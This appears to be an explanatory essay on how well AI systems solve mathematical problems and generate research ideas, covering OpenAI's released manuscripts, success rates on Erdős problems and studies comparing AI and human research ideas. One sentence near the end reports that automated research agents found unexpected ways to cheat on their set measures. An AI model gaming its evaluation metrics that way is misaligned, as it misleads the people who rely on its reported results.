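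Mathematicians who believe a conjecture have good reason to try to prove it, which may have delayed the discovery of a counterexample here. The Jacobian conjecture was also false, and several people had claimed to prove it. A system can spend a day trying to disprove a widely believed conjecture without the career risk a mathematician might face. This is only a possible explanation, and two famous cases are too few to confirm it.

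### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, all written by a model it had not released to the public. Many include proofs in Lean. The Next Web reports that the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in geometry.

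Mathematicians have had almost no time to read the manuscripts. Where there is a Lean proof, they still need to check whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, whether the result is new, and whether it matters. OpenAI acknowledges that arguments without a Lean proof may be wrong. Even if every manuscript holds up, 722 counts only successes, and we can't calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many problems the model tried and at what cost.

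### How many attempts failed?

Some research teams have reported their failures too. In early 2026 Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that it showed success rates of 1 to 2%, mostly on easier problems. Two teams from Google DeepMind tried large batches from Bloom's website, and Adamczewski and Bloom then tested a smaller set that Bloom had picked for difficulty and interest:

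| Attempt | Open problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind-led team, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per problem at up to $300, September 2026 | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, including repeated and costlier attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |

The rows can't be read as a trend, because the last two cover much harder problems than the others. The counts also depend on what one accepts as a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom examined the nine successes from May and found that they covered seven problems, only four of which were settled without qualification. The January team also found nine old solutions that Bloom's website had missed, which was useful but isn't the kind of discovery discussed here.

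One of the five problems that Astra solved dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns how small the largest number in a set of positive whole numbers can be if every selection from the set must have a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, but 1, 2 and 3 don't, because 1 + 2 = 3. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts. One of the successful attempts did not count towards the official score because it cost $405.

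An average success rate of a few per cent suggests that each attempt is a lottery ticket, but the repeated attempts show a different pattern. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the 1931 problem half the time and two others once in three attempts. On 56 further problems it failed in all 172 attempts. Altogether that is 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, the probability of solving a particular problem six times out of six would be

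0.073⁶ ≈ 1 in 7 million

So the low average comes from a few problems that Astra solves reliably or fairly often, and many that it hardly ever solves or can't solve at all. Problem 1196 seems to have been in the first group for GPT-5.4 Pro.

A user usually can't tell in advance which group a problem belongs to, but he can try many. Suppose 2% of the problems on a list are within a model's reach and a user tries 100 picked at random. The chance that he hits at least one is

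1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

He can do this without mathematical insight if he has a long list of good problems, enough money and a reliable way to check the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom spent more than $220,000 on computing to get their five solutions, or about $44,000 each.

Their September figures are already out of date as a measure of what AI systems can do. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, notes that OpenAI's October release solved many of the problems. It lists these separately from the official scores.

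### Who chooses the problem?

In all these cases the problem came from people. Erdős and his colleagues thought of the question about primitive sets, and Bloom put it on a list. In compiling that list, he often had to work out the most sensible version of a problem that Erdős had left vague. Price could pick a problem almost at random because others had already chosen carefully. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statement of a lemma is often much harder than proving it.

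Systems propose questions and results when people ask them to. Alexeev and colleagues took five of the remarks in their paper from GPT's suggestions and discarded several others. The help was modest but real, and people decided which suggestions to keep.

Chenglei Si and colleagues tested such suggestions on a larger scale in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had 49 experts each write a research idea on one of seven topics in the study of language models, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas were which, gave the AI ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.8. But of the about 4,000 ideas the system generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct.

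A proposal can look original because nobody has yet found out why it fails. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues therefore had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned AI or human ideas, spending more than 100 hours on each project. When reviewers judged the finished work, scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every main measure. This erased the AI ideas' earlier lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures. The first reviewers had seen only the proposals, and their preference for the AI ideas was a poor guide to which research would succeed. The study used a model from 2024, so a current one might do better.

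More recent evidence is mixed. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. The original authors may have favoured their own approach, and two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the agents started with good questions, so they failed in the many smaller choices that follow, such as what to measure and which result to pursue.

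A month later Anthropic reported that the best methods from its automated researchers had beaten ideas from 28 people on set measures. A fixed measure plays roughly the same role in research as the rules do in Go, because a system can try a method, see the score and keep what works. Systems seem to do best under these conditions. Comparing the best methods also favours whichever side can make more attempts. Somebody still has to choose the measure, and in Anthropic's earlier experiment with automated researchers, the agents found unexpected ways to cheat on theirs.

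OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". This could mean that the system would choose badly or that the company doesn't want it to choose, and the two have different consequences for the ceiling claim. What a company or a patient most wants to know depends partly on what they care about, so a system that overruled them would not be answering their question. But whether a line of research will succeed is a matter of fact, and people are often wrong about it. Si and colleagues measured this second kind of choice, picking research that will succeed, by having people do the work and then judging the results. On the evidence so far, people have been at least as good at it as the systems, but nothing about this kind of choice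 prevents systems from becoming better.
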